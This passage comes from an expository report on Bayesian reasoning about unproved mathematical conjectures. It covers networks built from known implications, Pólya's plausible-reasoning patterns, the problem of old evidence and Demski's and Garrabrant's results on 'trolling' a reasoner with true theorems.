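This network respects all the implications and keeps Williams's probability for every statement. It can also be used to answer the opening question. A proof of NEXP ≠ coNEXP would also prove P ≠ NP, and would raise the probability of SETH from 25% to 0.25/0.80, or about 31%. A refutation of ETH would lower the probability of P ≠ NP from 80% to 33% and that of NEXP ≠ coNEXP from 20% to about 8%.

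Assigning probabilities to the ten possible truth assignments takes nine numbers. The network needs only five because it assumes that the two branches are independent given P ≠ NP. Williams might not accept this assumption. He doubts several of these conjectures because new algorithms keep surprising him, and an algorithm surprising enough to refute ETH could reasonably lower his confidence in the other branch too, even if it did not refute P ≠ NP. He could represent this by adding an arrow between the branches or a parent such as "algorithms are far more powerful than people expect", but either change would require him to supply more numbers.

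### Why equivalent statements need one variable

Suppose A and B imply each other and the reasoner draws an arrow for each implication. The arrows form a cycle, which the definition forbids because multiplying the tables in a cycle may not give probabilities that add up to 1. Here, the table for A has 1 where B is true and 0 where B is false, and the table for B has 1 where A is true and 0 where A is false. The product of the entries is 1 × 1 = 1 when both statements are true, and also 1 when both are false. These products add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of the two cases. The tables also don't specify how probable either statement is.

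Once the base theory proves the two statements equivalent, merging them removes the cycle. The merged variable needs only one probability, and each formulation is true exactly when the variable is. The cycle-finding algorithm leaves no cycles between merged variables, so a reasoner can always turn a merged implication graph into a network, whether the arrows all follow the implications or all run against them.

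### One latent variable and many reports

In 2020, the Riemann hypothesis was an open conjecture with many known equivalents. The original statement is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from an easily described family, have real part 1/2. An equivalent statement is that the logarithmic integral, the standard smooth estimate of the number of primes up to x, is never wrong by more than a constant times √x ln x.

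A third version uses only ordinary arithmetic. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n. *Robin's inequality* is the statement that

σ(n) < e^γ n ln ln n

for every n above 5040, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. At 5040 itself the inequality fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,878.

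All of these formulations share one variable, which is *latent* because our reasoner in 2020 can't observe its value. They can observe things that depend on it: a computation of many zeros, a search for exceptions to Robin's inequality, a partial result about the primes, or an expert's opinion on any of the formulations. Each of these is a child of the latent variable in the network, with its own table giving the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

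The ratio of those two probabilities determines how far a report should move the reasoner. Suppose an expert on the zeta function says that its nontrivial zeros probably lie on the critical line, and the reasoner thinks the expert is four times as likely to say this if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the report makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second expert, asked only about Robin's inequality, is also optimistic, and the reasoner assigns this report the same 4 to 1 ratio. If the two reports are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

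A reasoner who kept unconnected variables for the zeros and for Robin's inequality would leave each at 0.80. The two probabilities would be equal, so they would satisfy both rules about implications, even though the reasoner had ignored half the evidence about each statement.

The opposite mistake is to count one report twice. If the second expert merely repeats what the first one told them, their report was certain to follow the first whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the probability stays at 0.80. The same holds if the second expert translates the first report from a statement about zeros into an equivalent one about divisors.

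Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that each expert is optimistic with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. Two optimistic reports then have probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it is false. The odds are therefore 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86. Overlap between the reports matters much more when there are more experts. Ten independent reports at 4 to 1 would give odds of about a million to one, which is far too much confidence to draw from ten people who have read the same papers. The network can represent the overlap with an arrow between reports or with a shared parent, such as a paper that all ten have read.

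Some reports are free of noise. A single number above 5040 that violated Robin's inequality would refute the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone could confirm the violation by adding up the number's divisors.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize when people with different models must share a latent variable. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when hers satisfies *mediation* and *redundancy*. Mediation means that the observations are independent given the variable, and redundancy means that each observation alone determines the variable. They also prove approximate versions of this result.

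Our merged variable satisfies mediation if the reports are independent in the required sense. It fails redundancy because a single report at 4 to 1 odds leaves a 20% chance that it is wrong. Grouping the reports can fix this. If we split 50 independent reports, each right 80% of the time, into two batches of 25, the majority in either batch is right more than 99.9% of the time, so each batch nearly determines the truth. Any variable that Bob uses to explain the agreement between the batches must then nearly determine the truth too. With only a few reports, Alice has no guarantee that Bob's variable will do so.

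### Pólya's patterns

The mathematician George Pólya described in the 1950s how mathematicians reason about conjectures they can't yet prove. In one of his patterns, A implies B, somebody proves B, and A becomes more credible. In another, somebody refutes A, and B becomes less credible. Both follow from the joint distribution. Suppose A implies B, P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.6. Then "A and B" has the same probability as A, and

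- P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5,
- P(B given not A) = (P(B) − P(A))/(1 − P(A)) = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43.

So a proof of B raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.5, and a refutation of A lowers that of B from 0.6 to 0.43. The first formula also shows why a surprising consequence is better evidence than an expected one. Proving B would have raised A only to 0.33 if B had started at 0.9, but to 0.94 if B had started at 0.32.

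Weaker evidence about B changes the probability of A less. If some evidence raises the probability of B from 0.6 to 0.8 and bears on A only through B, then the probability of A rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Pólya thought that such reasoning determines only the direction in which a belief should move, and that the amount depends on the person. In *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, the philosopher David Corfield recounts an argument Pólya gave for this. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravitation and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where they would find Neptune. Pólya estimated that a planet on the ecliptic had a 1 in 180 chance of being as close to the predicted place as Neptune was. He used this as P(B) in the formula. But P(A)/P(B) can't exceed 1, so the probability of Newton's theory before the discovery could have been at most 1/180, which is absurd for such a successful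 theory.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes found the error, a violation of monotonicity. Newton's theory implies the prediction, so the prediction was at least as probable as the theory. The 1/180 is P(B given not A), the probability of finding the planet there by luck. If Newton's theory had a probability of 0.9, then P(B) was 0.9 + 0.1/180, and the discovery raised the theory's probability to about 0.9994 (from odds of 9:1 to 1,620:1). According to Corfield, Pólya accepted the correction but had other reasons for avoiding numbers, such as the difficulty of comparing different kinds of evidence.

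Pearl made a different objection, that patterns relating only two statements can mislead. Rain wets grass, so wet grass normally makes rain more credible, but it is no evidence of rain if you can see that the sprinkler is running. Corfield adds an arithmetical example. Any number divisible by 4 is even, but someone who learns that a number is either 2 or 6 learns both that it is even and that it isn't divisible by 4.

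Both examples are consistent with the formula, which gives the effect of learning B and nothing else. In the first, the sprinkler had already made wet grass certain, so P(B) was 1 and learning B couldn't raise P(A). In the second, the person learnt more than B and has to condition on all of it. Likewise, if somebody proves a consequence of a conjecture by a method that obviously fails for the conjecture itself, a mathematician may well learn something discouraging from the proof as well as the encouraging fact that the consequence is true.

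### What moves mathematicians' beliefs

A conjecture about all whole numbers implies each of its instances, so Pólya's first pattern suggests that verifying instances should raise its probability. It is hard to say by how much. Corfield begins with Laplace's *rule of succession*, which treats the instances like balls drawn from a bag of unknown composition. After m successes and no failures, the probability that the next n trials all succeed is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After a billion successes, the probability that the next billion trials all succeed is about one half. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so under this rule no amount of checking can give a universal conjecture a positive probability.

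The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Corfield cites, accepts this when instances are the only evidence. But he argues that a conjecture gets its positive probability from background knowledge, which mathematicians almost always have. Laplace's rule also seems a poor model of arithmetic, because the "balls" in arithmetic are consequences of the same few axioms.

Even if a statement starts with a positive probability, repeated checks of the same kind soon add little to it. If A implies both B and C, then after a proof of B, a proof of C multiplies the probability of A by 1/P(C given B). When C is very similar to B, P(C given B) is already close to 1. Corfield noted in 2001 that computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for the first 1.5 billion zeros. He thought that another 100 million would hardly have mattered, but that 100 million around the 10²⁰th zero, which people had also checked,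 were worth a little more.

In other cases a few checks are almost conclusive. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in the expansion of the *j-function* from nineteenth-century work on elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883. That is the smallest dimension above 1 in which the "monster", a huge symmetry group from a different part of mathematics, can act irreducibly. People told him he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficient, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and 21,296,876 is the monster's next such dimension. Further coefficients fitted as well, and after three or four of them a connection was nearly certain. Richard Borcherds eventually explained it. These checks differ from those of the zeros because each new match would have been an extraordinary coincidence if the two subjects were unrelated.

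Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, makes a similar point about Goldbach's conjecture, which computers had verified up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that such checks should add little confidence, since all the numbers we can check are tiny compared with almost all others. Gowers answers that this is a problem only if there is reason to think small numbers are unrepresentative. For Goldbach's conjecture, small numbers seem unrepresentative in a way that makes the checks more reassuring, because larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways.

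He finds much better evidence in the number of ways an even number can be written as a sum of two primes. Primes behave in many respects like a random set that avoids multiples of small numbers. This model gives an approximate count of representations for each even number, and predicts, for example, that even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many as other even numbers. The counts are remarkably accurate. In a network, the random model would be a parent of Goldbach's conjecture, and the counts would be the model's other children. A precise count is unlikely to be right if the model is wrong, so each accurate count is strong evidence for the model, and the model makes Goldbach's conjecture very probable.

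Analogies fit the same structure. Corfield explains that, for Pólya, the strength of an analogy between A and B depends on the hope of finding a common ground H from which both would follow. Suppose H has probability 0.2 and implies both, and that without H, A and B are independent and each has probability 0.4. A and B then each have probability 0.52. A proof of B raises the probability of H to 0.2/0.52, about 0.38, which raises that of A to about 0.63. Mathematicians have reasoned like this about the Riemann hypothesis. André Weil proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields, and Christopher Deninger, whom Corfield quotes, considered the analogy "certainly the best reason" to believe the original.

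Since the truth of a mathematical statement is fixed, Gowers also suggests that these probabilities refer less to whether it is true than to whether a reason for it is likely to exist. He connects truth and reasons with a "no-miracle principle", according to which a surprising statement won't be true unless it is true for a reason. For example, if some digit became too rare in the expansion of pi, there would have to be an explanation, and nearly all the explanations he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. Computers had found no such bias in 62.8 trillion digits.

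He admits that reasons can stay hidden for a long time. The number e^(π√163) has twelve nines after the decimal point but isn't a whole number, and number theorists know why it comes so close. That pattern lasts a long time and then stops. If pi looked random for trillions of digits and then didn't, the pattern would have to start late, and he finds it much harder to imagine a reason for that. The principle applies only to fairly natural statements, so a network that used it would need some judgment of naturalness as an input.

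### Networks built from proofs

So far the variables have been whole conjectures. Williamson (2001), in *Bayesian Networks for Logical Reasoning*, proposes adding the steps of proofs to the network. He describes mathematics as "not a list of theorems but a web of beliefs", which mathematicians constantly revise. Someone looking for a proof is unsure whether the conjecture is true, which lemmas to use and which techniques will work. Williamson argues that Bayesian networks suit this uncertainty as well as they suit causes and effects.

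Williamson's case depends on an analogy between implication and causation. He claims that logical influence satisfies the same independence and irrelevance conditions as causal influence. Independence means that once we know whether a statement's direct premises are true, learning about other statements that don't depend on it doesn't change its probability. Irrelevance means roughly that adding a new conclusion to the network shouldn't by itself change the probabilities of the premises. He also observes that proof graphs are sparse, since the usual rules of inference have few premises. Each probability table therefore stays small, with only four rows for a step with two premises.

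These conditions are most plausible for a proof with clearly separate lemmas. They also make premises independent when the premises have no common source, and this assumption produced the impossible 83.5% for P ≠ NP. A common author, a shared definition or a general belief about algorithms can connect two premises even when neither helps prove the other. A chapter of Williamson's *Bayesian Nets and Causality* sets out a general framework for reasoning about logical and causal relations together. *On the Combination of Logical and Probabilistic Models for Information Analysis* (Wang, Byrnes and colleagues, 2012) automates part of the construction by converting computer-generated proofs into Bayesian networks and joining them to causal models of a subject.

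Asvin G.'s *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2025, revised in 2026) centres its account of discovery on a network of beliefs. The network's arrows stand for implications, but information flows along them in both directions, as in Pólya's patterns. A mathematician looks for auxiliary questions whose answers would give information about the main conjecture, tries to settle them, updates the network and chooses new questions. If her belief in the conjecture falls far enough, she starts trying to prove its negation.

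This makes sense of the idea that a calculation can be informative even though its result was never random. In Asvin G.'s example, a calculation moves confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%. By the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, this provides about 0.71 bits of information, compared with one bit for a full proof. Trying one more arrangement of dominoes on a chessboard with two opposite corners removed provides almost no information about whether dominoes can cover the board. Noticing that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners have the same colour, settles the question. Asvin G. argues that mathematics often needs new concepts such as this colouring, and a network with a fixed list of statements doesn't contain them until somebody adds them. He doesn't give a rule for updating the beliefs and says that the precise mechanism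 is an open question.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, specify a mechanism and apply it to real proofs. They start from a problem they trace to David Hume, that small doubts add up over a long argument. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, a proof with more than 700 steps probably contains a mistake. Yet mathematicians are very confident of much longer proofs.

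Their data are 48 proofs in Coq, a proof-checking system like Lean, and networks from four human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They broke each Coq proof into its smallest parts and merged identical ones. The networks range in size from 40 to 174,597 claims. Most claims depend on only a few others, but a few claims support hundreds of times more of the argument than the average claim.

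The model comes from the physics of magnets. Each claim is either true or false in the reader's mind, and every link in the proof pulls the two claims it connects toward the same value. A parameter β sets the strength of the pull. For a single link, the chance of a mismatch is

ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)),

so an error rate of 1% corresponds to a β of about 2.3. The simulation starts with a mild bias toward truth, typically 75%, and then repeatedly reconsiders each claim in the light of its neighbours. A claim's degree of belief is the share of the time it spends as true. The pull works in both directions: premises support conclusions, which Viteri and DeDeo call deduction, and believable conclusions support premises, which they call abduction.

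As the error rate falls past a certain point, confidence jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty. A single chain of reasoning gets weaker with length, but the number of separate paths between two claims can grow fast enough to compensate. At an error rate of 1% per step, most of the Coq theorems ended with a degree of belief above 99%, and many above 99.9%. Euclid and Apollonius also passed 99.9%. Wiles's proof reached only 94%, partly because he didn't restate his reliance on common lemmas every time, which left the network sparse. Spinoza's *Ethics*, the only nonmathematical text, reached 91%.

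The proofs also divide into modules whose claims have more links to each other than to the rest, so a reader can become sure of one module while still doubting another. Confidence in deduction, from premises to conclusions, has to stay balanced with confidence in abduction, from conclusions back to premises. If a reader trusts abduction much more than deduction, influence runs mostly one way, fewer paths remain, and confidence in the theorem can fall.

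Viteri and DeDeo offer this result only as a plausible explanation of why proofs persuade people. Disbelief spreads through these networks as easily as belief, so the near-certainty depends partly on the generous starting value of 75%. A flawed theorem with many reasonable consequences could produce the same jump, and they had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison. The model also treats errors at each link as independent, which is much closer to the 0.94 case than the 0.80 case in the two-expert example, but one misunderstood definition can undermine a hundred links at once.

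### Can a theorem be evidence?

In *Bayesianism in Math*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) argues that giving probabilities to conjectures fails for mathematical reasons. Standard probability theory starts with a set of possible worlds, and for mathematics these would presumably be models of the axioms. This amounts to the full coherence of the first section, so any conjecture that the axioms settle has probability 0 or 1. If the axioms don't settle a conjecture, its probability can lie in between, but no theorem can change it, because every theorem already has probability 1 and learning it has no effect. Either way, Pólya's first pattern would be impossible, because a proof of B could never raise the probability of A.

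Corfield responds by giving up logical omniscience and applying the rules only to implications the reasoner knows. Shalizi, who later read Corfield's book on the subject, replies that Corfield never says what should replace standard probability theory after giving up so much of it.

This question has a good answer for a finite list of statements. Let the possible worlds be the truth assignments that no known proof excludes, as in the coherence check. There are finitely many such worlds, so any weights on them that add up to 1 give an ordinary probability space. A theorem that nobody has proved can have probability 0.6 in this space, and learning that it is true changes the probabilities of other statements. Every network in this section uses a space of this kind. However, some of these worlds are in fact impossible, and the set of worlds shrinks whenever somebody finds a new implication.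 The approach also doesn't extend to assigning probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic at once.

Shalizi's second objection is harder to answer. To update on evidence, the reasoner needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the conjecture were false, and "false" covers possibilities that nobody has thought of. Checked instances are especially awkward because we can't learn this probability from the checks themselves. Suppose a conjecture starts at even odds and passes a billion checks. If a false conjecture of this kind would have had a 10% chance of passing them all, the conjecture's probability rises to 0.91. If the chance was 90%, because counterexamples tend to be enormous, it rises only to 0.53.

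Gowers's approach helps a little here, because one can ask why a first failure would come only after the billionth case. Evidence that would be improbable under almost any alternative also helps, such as the monster's dimensions or the counts of Goldbach representations. A reasoner with only a long list of passed checks will have to guess, and should probably try both figures to see how much the result depends on the guess.

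## Revising the probabilities when a new implication is proved

So far this report has treated the known implications as fixed. When someone proves a new one, a truth assignment that had some probability turns out to be impossible, and its probability has to go to the other assignments.

Suppose a reasoner gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4, and treats them as independent. Then someone proves that A implies B. To condition on A → B, the reasoner rules out "A and not B" and divides the probabilities of the other three cases by their total, 0.64.

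| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| A true, B false | 0.36 | 0 |
| B true, A false | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| A and B both false | 0.24 | 0.375 |

A falls from 0.6 to 0.375, and B rises from 0.4 to 0.625.

Conditioning on A → B can never raise the probability of A or lower that of B. It multiplies the odds of A by P(B given A), which is 0.4 here, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.6. The probability of a conjecture therefore drops only slightly if the reasoner already thought the consequence likely given the conjecture, and drops a lot if they thought it unlikely.

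This fall in the probability of A is consistent with Pólya's pattern, in which proving a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. If B is then proved, the probability of A rises from 0.375 to 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. This is exactly its value before the implication was proved, because the reasoner originally treated A and B as independent.

### Why the answer isn't 0.5 for both

The nearest-coherent repair would move both probabilities to 0.5. That gives probability 0 to the case where B is true and A is false, so in effect it treats the two statements as equivalent, although nobody has proved that B implies A. Conditioning gives that case a probability of 0.25.

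The repair uses only the probabilities of A and B, while conditioning also uses their joint distribution. If the reasoner never really believed that A and B were independent, there is little reason to trust 0.375 and 0.625. With A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, "A and B" can have any probability from 0 to 0.4, so conditioning can put A anywhere from 0 to 0.5 and B anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Conditioning gives 0.5 for both, as the repair does, only if "A and B" had probability 0.4, which means that the reasoner was already sure that B implies A. Even then, the two methods agree only because of these particular starting probabilities. If A starts at 0.95 and B at 0.55, the repair moves both to 0.75, but conditioning moves both to about 0.92 for a reasoner who was sure that B implies A.

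Independence is easy to assume but can have strange effects. Suppose ten independent conjectures each have probability 0.7, and someone then proves that each implies the next. Conditioning on these nine proofs lowers the probability of the first conjecture to 0.57 and raises that of the last to 0.9999. Nobody should be that sure of a conjecture because of proofs that only connect it to other conjectures. This happens because the independent distribution assigned probability 0.21 to each of the nine cases where one conjecture is true and the next is false, which is a definite opinion about each implication that the reasoner probably never held.

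Proving a new implication can also change the probabilities of statements outside it. In the network built from Williams's probabilities, a proof that ETH implies NEXP ≠ EXP would lower ETH from 70% to 57% and raise NEXP ≠ EXP from 45% to 65%. It would also lower P ≠ NP from 80% to 71%, because it rules out the case where ETH is true and NEXP = EXP, and P ≠ NP is true in that case. A complexity theorist might well refuse to lower P ≠ NP, which would be a reason to revise the assumption that the two branches are independent given P ≠ NP.

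Conditioning on A → B also assumes that the proof was equally likely to turn up in each of the three remaining cases. This assumption can be wrong, because two statements may be true for the same underlying reason, which may make a proof connecting them easier to find. If the reasoner thinks the proof was twice as likely to appear when A and B are both true as in the other two cases, the probability of A falls only to 0.545. If the proof was more than two and a half times as likely, the probability rises.

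### Merging two variables

A proof that A and B are equivalent rules out the two cases where exactly one of them is true. Suppose A and B were independent before the proof, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Both are true with probability 0.45 and both are false with probability 0.05, so the merged variable has probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If both start at 0.9, the remaining cases have probabilities 0.81 and 0.01, and the merged variable has probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988.

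In general, the odds multiply. In the first example, odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 give 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, so the variable at 0.5 has no influence. In the second, 9 to 1 and 9 to 1 give 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. Averaging the probabilities, as in the repair, would have given 0.7 and 0.9.

An increase from 0.9 to 0.988 is right if two separate bodies of evidence support one statement. If the reasoner gave both formulations 0.9 because of the same computer search, the increase counts that search twice, and the merged variable should stay at 0.9. The error comes from treating the two judgments as independent, not from conditioning. A reasoner who knew that both depended on one search might have given "both true" a probability close to 0.9 and "both false" close to 0.1. Removing the two cases where only one formulation is true would then have changed little.

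Multiplying the odds of two equivalent formulations can count the starting odds twice, even when the evidence for each doesn't overlap. Suppose the reasoner gives any conjecture of this type a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, before looking at it closely. Separate evidence then raises the odds of each formulation to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying 9 by 9 would include the starting odds twice. Because the formulations are the same conjecture, the starting odds should count once, which gives 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.953.

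It is safer to set the two old probabilities aside and rebuild the merged variable from the evidence:

1. List everything that influenced either probability, and note where each item came from.
2. Delete repetitions, including the same fact in two wordings. Group items that share a source.
3. Choose one starting probability for the merged statement, before any of this evidence.
4. For each group, estimate how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false, taking the groups already counted as given.
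5. Multiply the starting odds by these ratios.
6. Attach all the arrows of both old variables to the new one, and check its probability against its neighbours.

For example, suppose the starting odds are even and three pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 3. A computer search influenced the probabilities of both A and B, a heuristic argument influenced only A's, and an analogy influenced only B's. A and B each had odds of 9 to 1. The merged variable has odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. This lies between the 0.9 for entirely shared grounds and the 0.988 for entirely separate ones.

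Some people prefer to add logarithms. Howson (2017) notes in *Putting on the Garber Style* that the logarithm of the ratio, which I. J. Good called the "weight of evidence", adds up over pieces of evidence that are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation.

### When the consequence is already known

A proof that A implies B has no effect on a reasoner who updates by conditioning and already knows B, because the case "A and not B" had probability 0 before the proof. Yet such discoveries do change people's minds. A mathematician who learns that a conjecture would give a quick proof of a famous, difficult theorem may well become more confident of the conjecture.

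The best-known case comes from physics. By 1915 astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory of gravitation couldn't fully explain. Einstein found that general relativity predicted an extra turn of 43 seconds of arc per century, and the observed figure was 45, give or take 5. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians can't count this match as support for the theory by conditioning on it, because the evidence already had probability 1 and conditioning on something certain changes no probabilities. This is the *problem of old evidence*.

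Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, attributes the problem of old evidence to the assumption of logical omniscience. Someone who sees every consequence of a theory at once has already counted the old evidence when they first give the theory a probability. Einstein, however, learned only in 1915 that his theory implied a known fact about Mercury. Garber adds that a known fact shouldn't support a theory designed to fit it, since its inventor already knew that the theory implied the fact.

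Garber considers two ways to model this kind of learning. In the first, which he calls *evolving probability*, the reasoner raises P(B given A) to 1 and then changes whatever else is necessary to restore coherence. He objects that this could lower P(A), raise it or leave it unchanged, and the model doesn't determine which. Both 0.375 and 0.5 are permissible answers to the first example. The model also fails on old evidence, because P(B given A) is already 1 when B is certain.

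Garber proposes treating "A implies B" as an extra statement with its own probability, and conditioning on it. This statement differs from the conditional A → B, because a reasoner who is certain of B must also be certain of A → B, but may not know whether B can be derived from A.

To make this coherent, Garber gives up global Bayesianism, his name for the ambition to build a scientific robot with one language for everything. He compares his local version to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements relevant to the problem. The possible worlds are then the combinations of truth values for those statements. Garber treats "A implies B" as one of these statements, with no internal structure, and adds the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true.

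Garber proves that this rule doesn't force the reasoner to be certain about implications. He also proves, apart from some trivial cases, that for any probabilities of A and "A implies B" strictly between 0 and 1, there are coherent distributions in which B is certain and learning "A implies B" raises A. In his example, A and "A implies B" each have probability 0.4:

| | A implies B | A doesn't imply B |
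|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Learning that A implies B removes the right-hand column and raises A from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The proof shows only that the probability of A can rise. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, A and "A implies B" would still have probability 0.4 each, but the same discovery would lower the probability of A to 0.25. To expect an increase, the reasoner needs a reason to think that a true theory is more likely than a false one to imply the known fact. Howson credits the philosopher John Earman with a later refinement that guarantees the increase.

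### Objections to Garber

Howson reports Ellery Eells's objection that the calculator gives probability 1 to a tautology of the form "if U then V", but may give a lower probability to "H implies E" even when H and E have exactly the same logical forms as U and V. Garber had anticipated this objection. He answers that being certain a sentence is true differs from being certain it is valid, and suggests a further rule that gives probability 1 to implications that are plain tautologies in the calculator's language. Harder implications remain uncertain, as they should for anyone who hasn't found the proof.

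Howson also finds it bizarre that an implication could confirm a physical theory, because claims about what follows from what are claims of arithmetic, since one can number the formulas and turn proofs into calculations. It isn't odd for an implication to confirm a mathematical conjecture, where the evidence is mathematics anyway, though it may be odd for general relativity.

Howson mainly objects that Garber gets the physics wrong. Einstein and nearly every physicist since have said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, while on Garber's account the confirmation came from the discovery that the theory implied this motion. Howson prefers to ask how probable the observation is given each theory and the background knowledge, with the observation itself removed from that knowledge. The observation is practically certain given general relativity and extremely improbable given the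 older theory, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous regardless of when the observation was made.

Howson explains well why Mercury is evidence for general relativity, but his account is less helpful for revising probabilities after a proof. He accepts that, under the usual axioms, learning a mathematical truth can't confirm anything, and his calculation begins after the implication has been found. Someone with a list of conjectures also needs to know how to revise their probabilities when they find the implication, and Garber's model at least provides a way to do that.

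Later versions replace strict implication with explanation. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) use two extra statements: that the hypothesis adequately explains the evidence, and that its nearest competitor does. If four conditions on the probabilities hold, learning the first statement raises the probability of the hypothesis, whatever the probability of the evidence. Howson replies that the background knowledge should already settle what counts as an adequate explanation. If so, the first statement, when true, is equivalent to a logical truth, and the old problem returns. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive Explanation and Garber-Style Solutions to the Problem of Old Evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument, but calls Hartmann and Fitelson's version and a similar proposal by Jan Sprenger "either unsound or under-motivated". Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins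 of Old Evidence*, take another approach, in which a hypothesis becomes more probable when people grow more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know.

### Leading a reasoner up and down with true theorems

A proof that A implies B usually lowers the probability of A, so someone who chooses which proofs a reasoner sees can control the reasoner's probabilities. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a *troll* who presents only correct proofs can drive the probability of an unsettled statement as low or as high as the troll likes.

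The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, takes Peano arithmetic as the base theory and assumes four things about the reasoner:

- A program can compute the probabilities.
- They obey the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- No theorem has probability 0.
- On seeing a proof of a theorem, the reasoner conditions on the theorem.

The argument starts from the fact that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and "no" to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. Let A be a statement with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

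1. Consider the test "is P(T given A) above one half?" If it gave the right answer for every theorem and every refutable sentence, it would be a program of the impossible kind. So it must fail somewhere.
2. If it fails on a theorem T, then P(T given A) is at most one half. If it fails on a refutable sentence, the negation of that sentence is a theorem whose probability given A is below one half. In both cases the troll has a theorem T that A makes no better than an even bet.
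3. Since T is a theorem, so is A → T. The troll shows the reasoner a proof of A → T, without pointing out that T is true by itself.
4. The reasoner removes the case "A and not T", which multiplies the odds of A by P(T given A), as in the first example of this section. The odds at least halve.
5. The new probabilities still satisfy the four assumptions, so the troll can start again. Ten proofs take A from even odds to 1 in 1,025 or lower.
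6. To raise A, the troll does the same to "not A".

Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Many people trust the axiom a little less after hearing this. The troll's theorems are all true, but the reasoner doesn't know that yet, so it counts each one as a dubious consequence of A.

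Demski first proved the result for a reasoner who conditions on "T is provable" rather than on T. In that setting, he also proved that a troll can make some probabilities swing forever without converging. According to his follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, trolling is fairly easy, and a troll who can't find theorems that halve the odds can use weaker ones. If each proof lowers the odds by only 1%, about 70 proofs will halve them.

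A troll can't keep changing a reasoner's probabilities forever if the list of statements is fixed and finite, because every proof that changes them rules out at least one of finitely many truth assignments. The troll therefore depends on adding new statements to the list. Ordinary research does too, and Demski worries less about malicious trolls than about mathematicians who are "trolling themselves". Someone who distrusts a conjecture and spends a year deriving unwelcome consequences from it will repeatedly lower its probability, even if all of those consequences are theorems.

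An obvious remedy is to take the source of the proofs into account. Someone who knows that a friend is showing them only the red balls from a pit won't conclude that most of the balls are red. Demski mentions this suggestion but says he hasn't found a good way to model it.

### Infinitely many assumptions

Scott Garrabrant uses the same halving trick in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, without assuming that the probabilities are computable. He asks for a function that gives a probability to any statement, given any consistent set of assumptions, and that satisfies three conditions:

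- If the assumptions prove that exactly one of several statements is true, the probabilities of those statements add up to 1.
- The probability of "A and B" is the probability of B times the probability of A once B joins the assumptions.
- If A implies every member of a set of statements, adding that set to the assumptions doesn't lower the probability of A.

Garrabrant proves that any such function is sometimes certain of a statement that the assumptions don't prove. Let A be a statement that the axioms leave open, and let B be a statement such that neither A → B nor A → not B is provable. At least one of "A and B" and "A and not B" has no more than half of A's probability. If "A and B" does, we assume A → B, and otherwise we assume A → not B. This at least halves the odds of A, and we repeat it endlessly, with a new B each time. "Not A" implies all the assumptions, because a conditional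 is true whenever its first part is false. So by the third condition, "not A" is at least as probable given the whole infinite collection as it was at any stage. If A started with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, it must end at 0, although the collection doesn't refute it.

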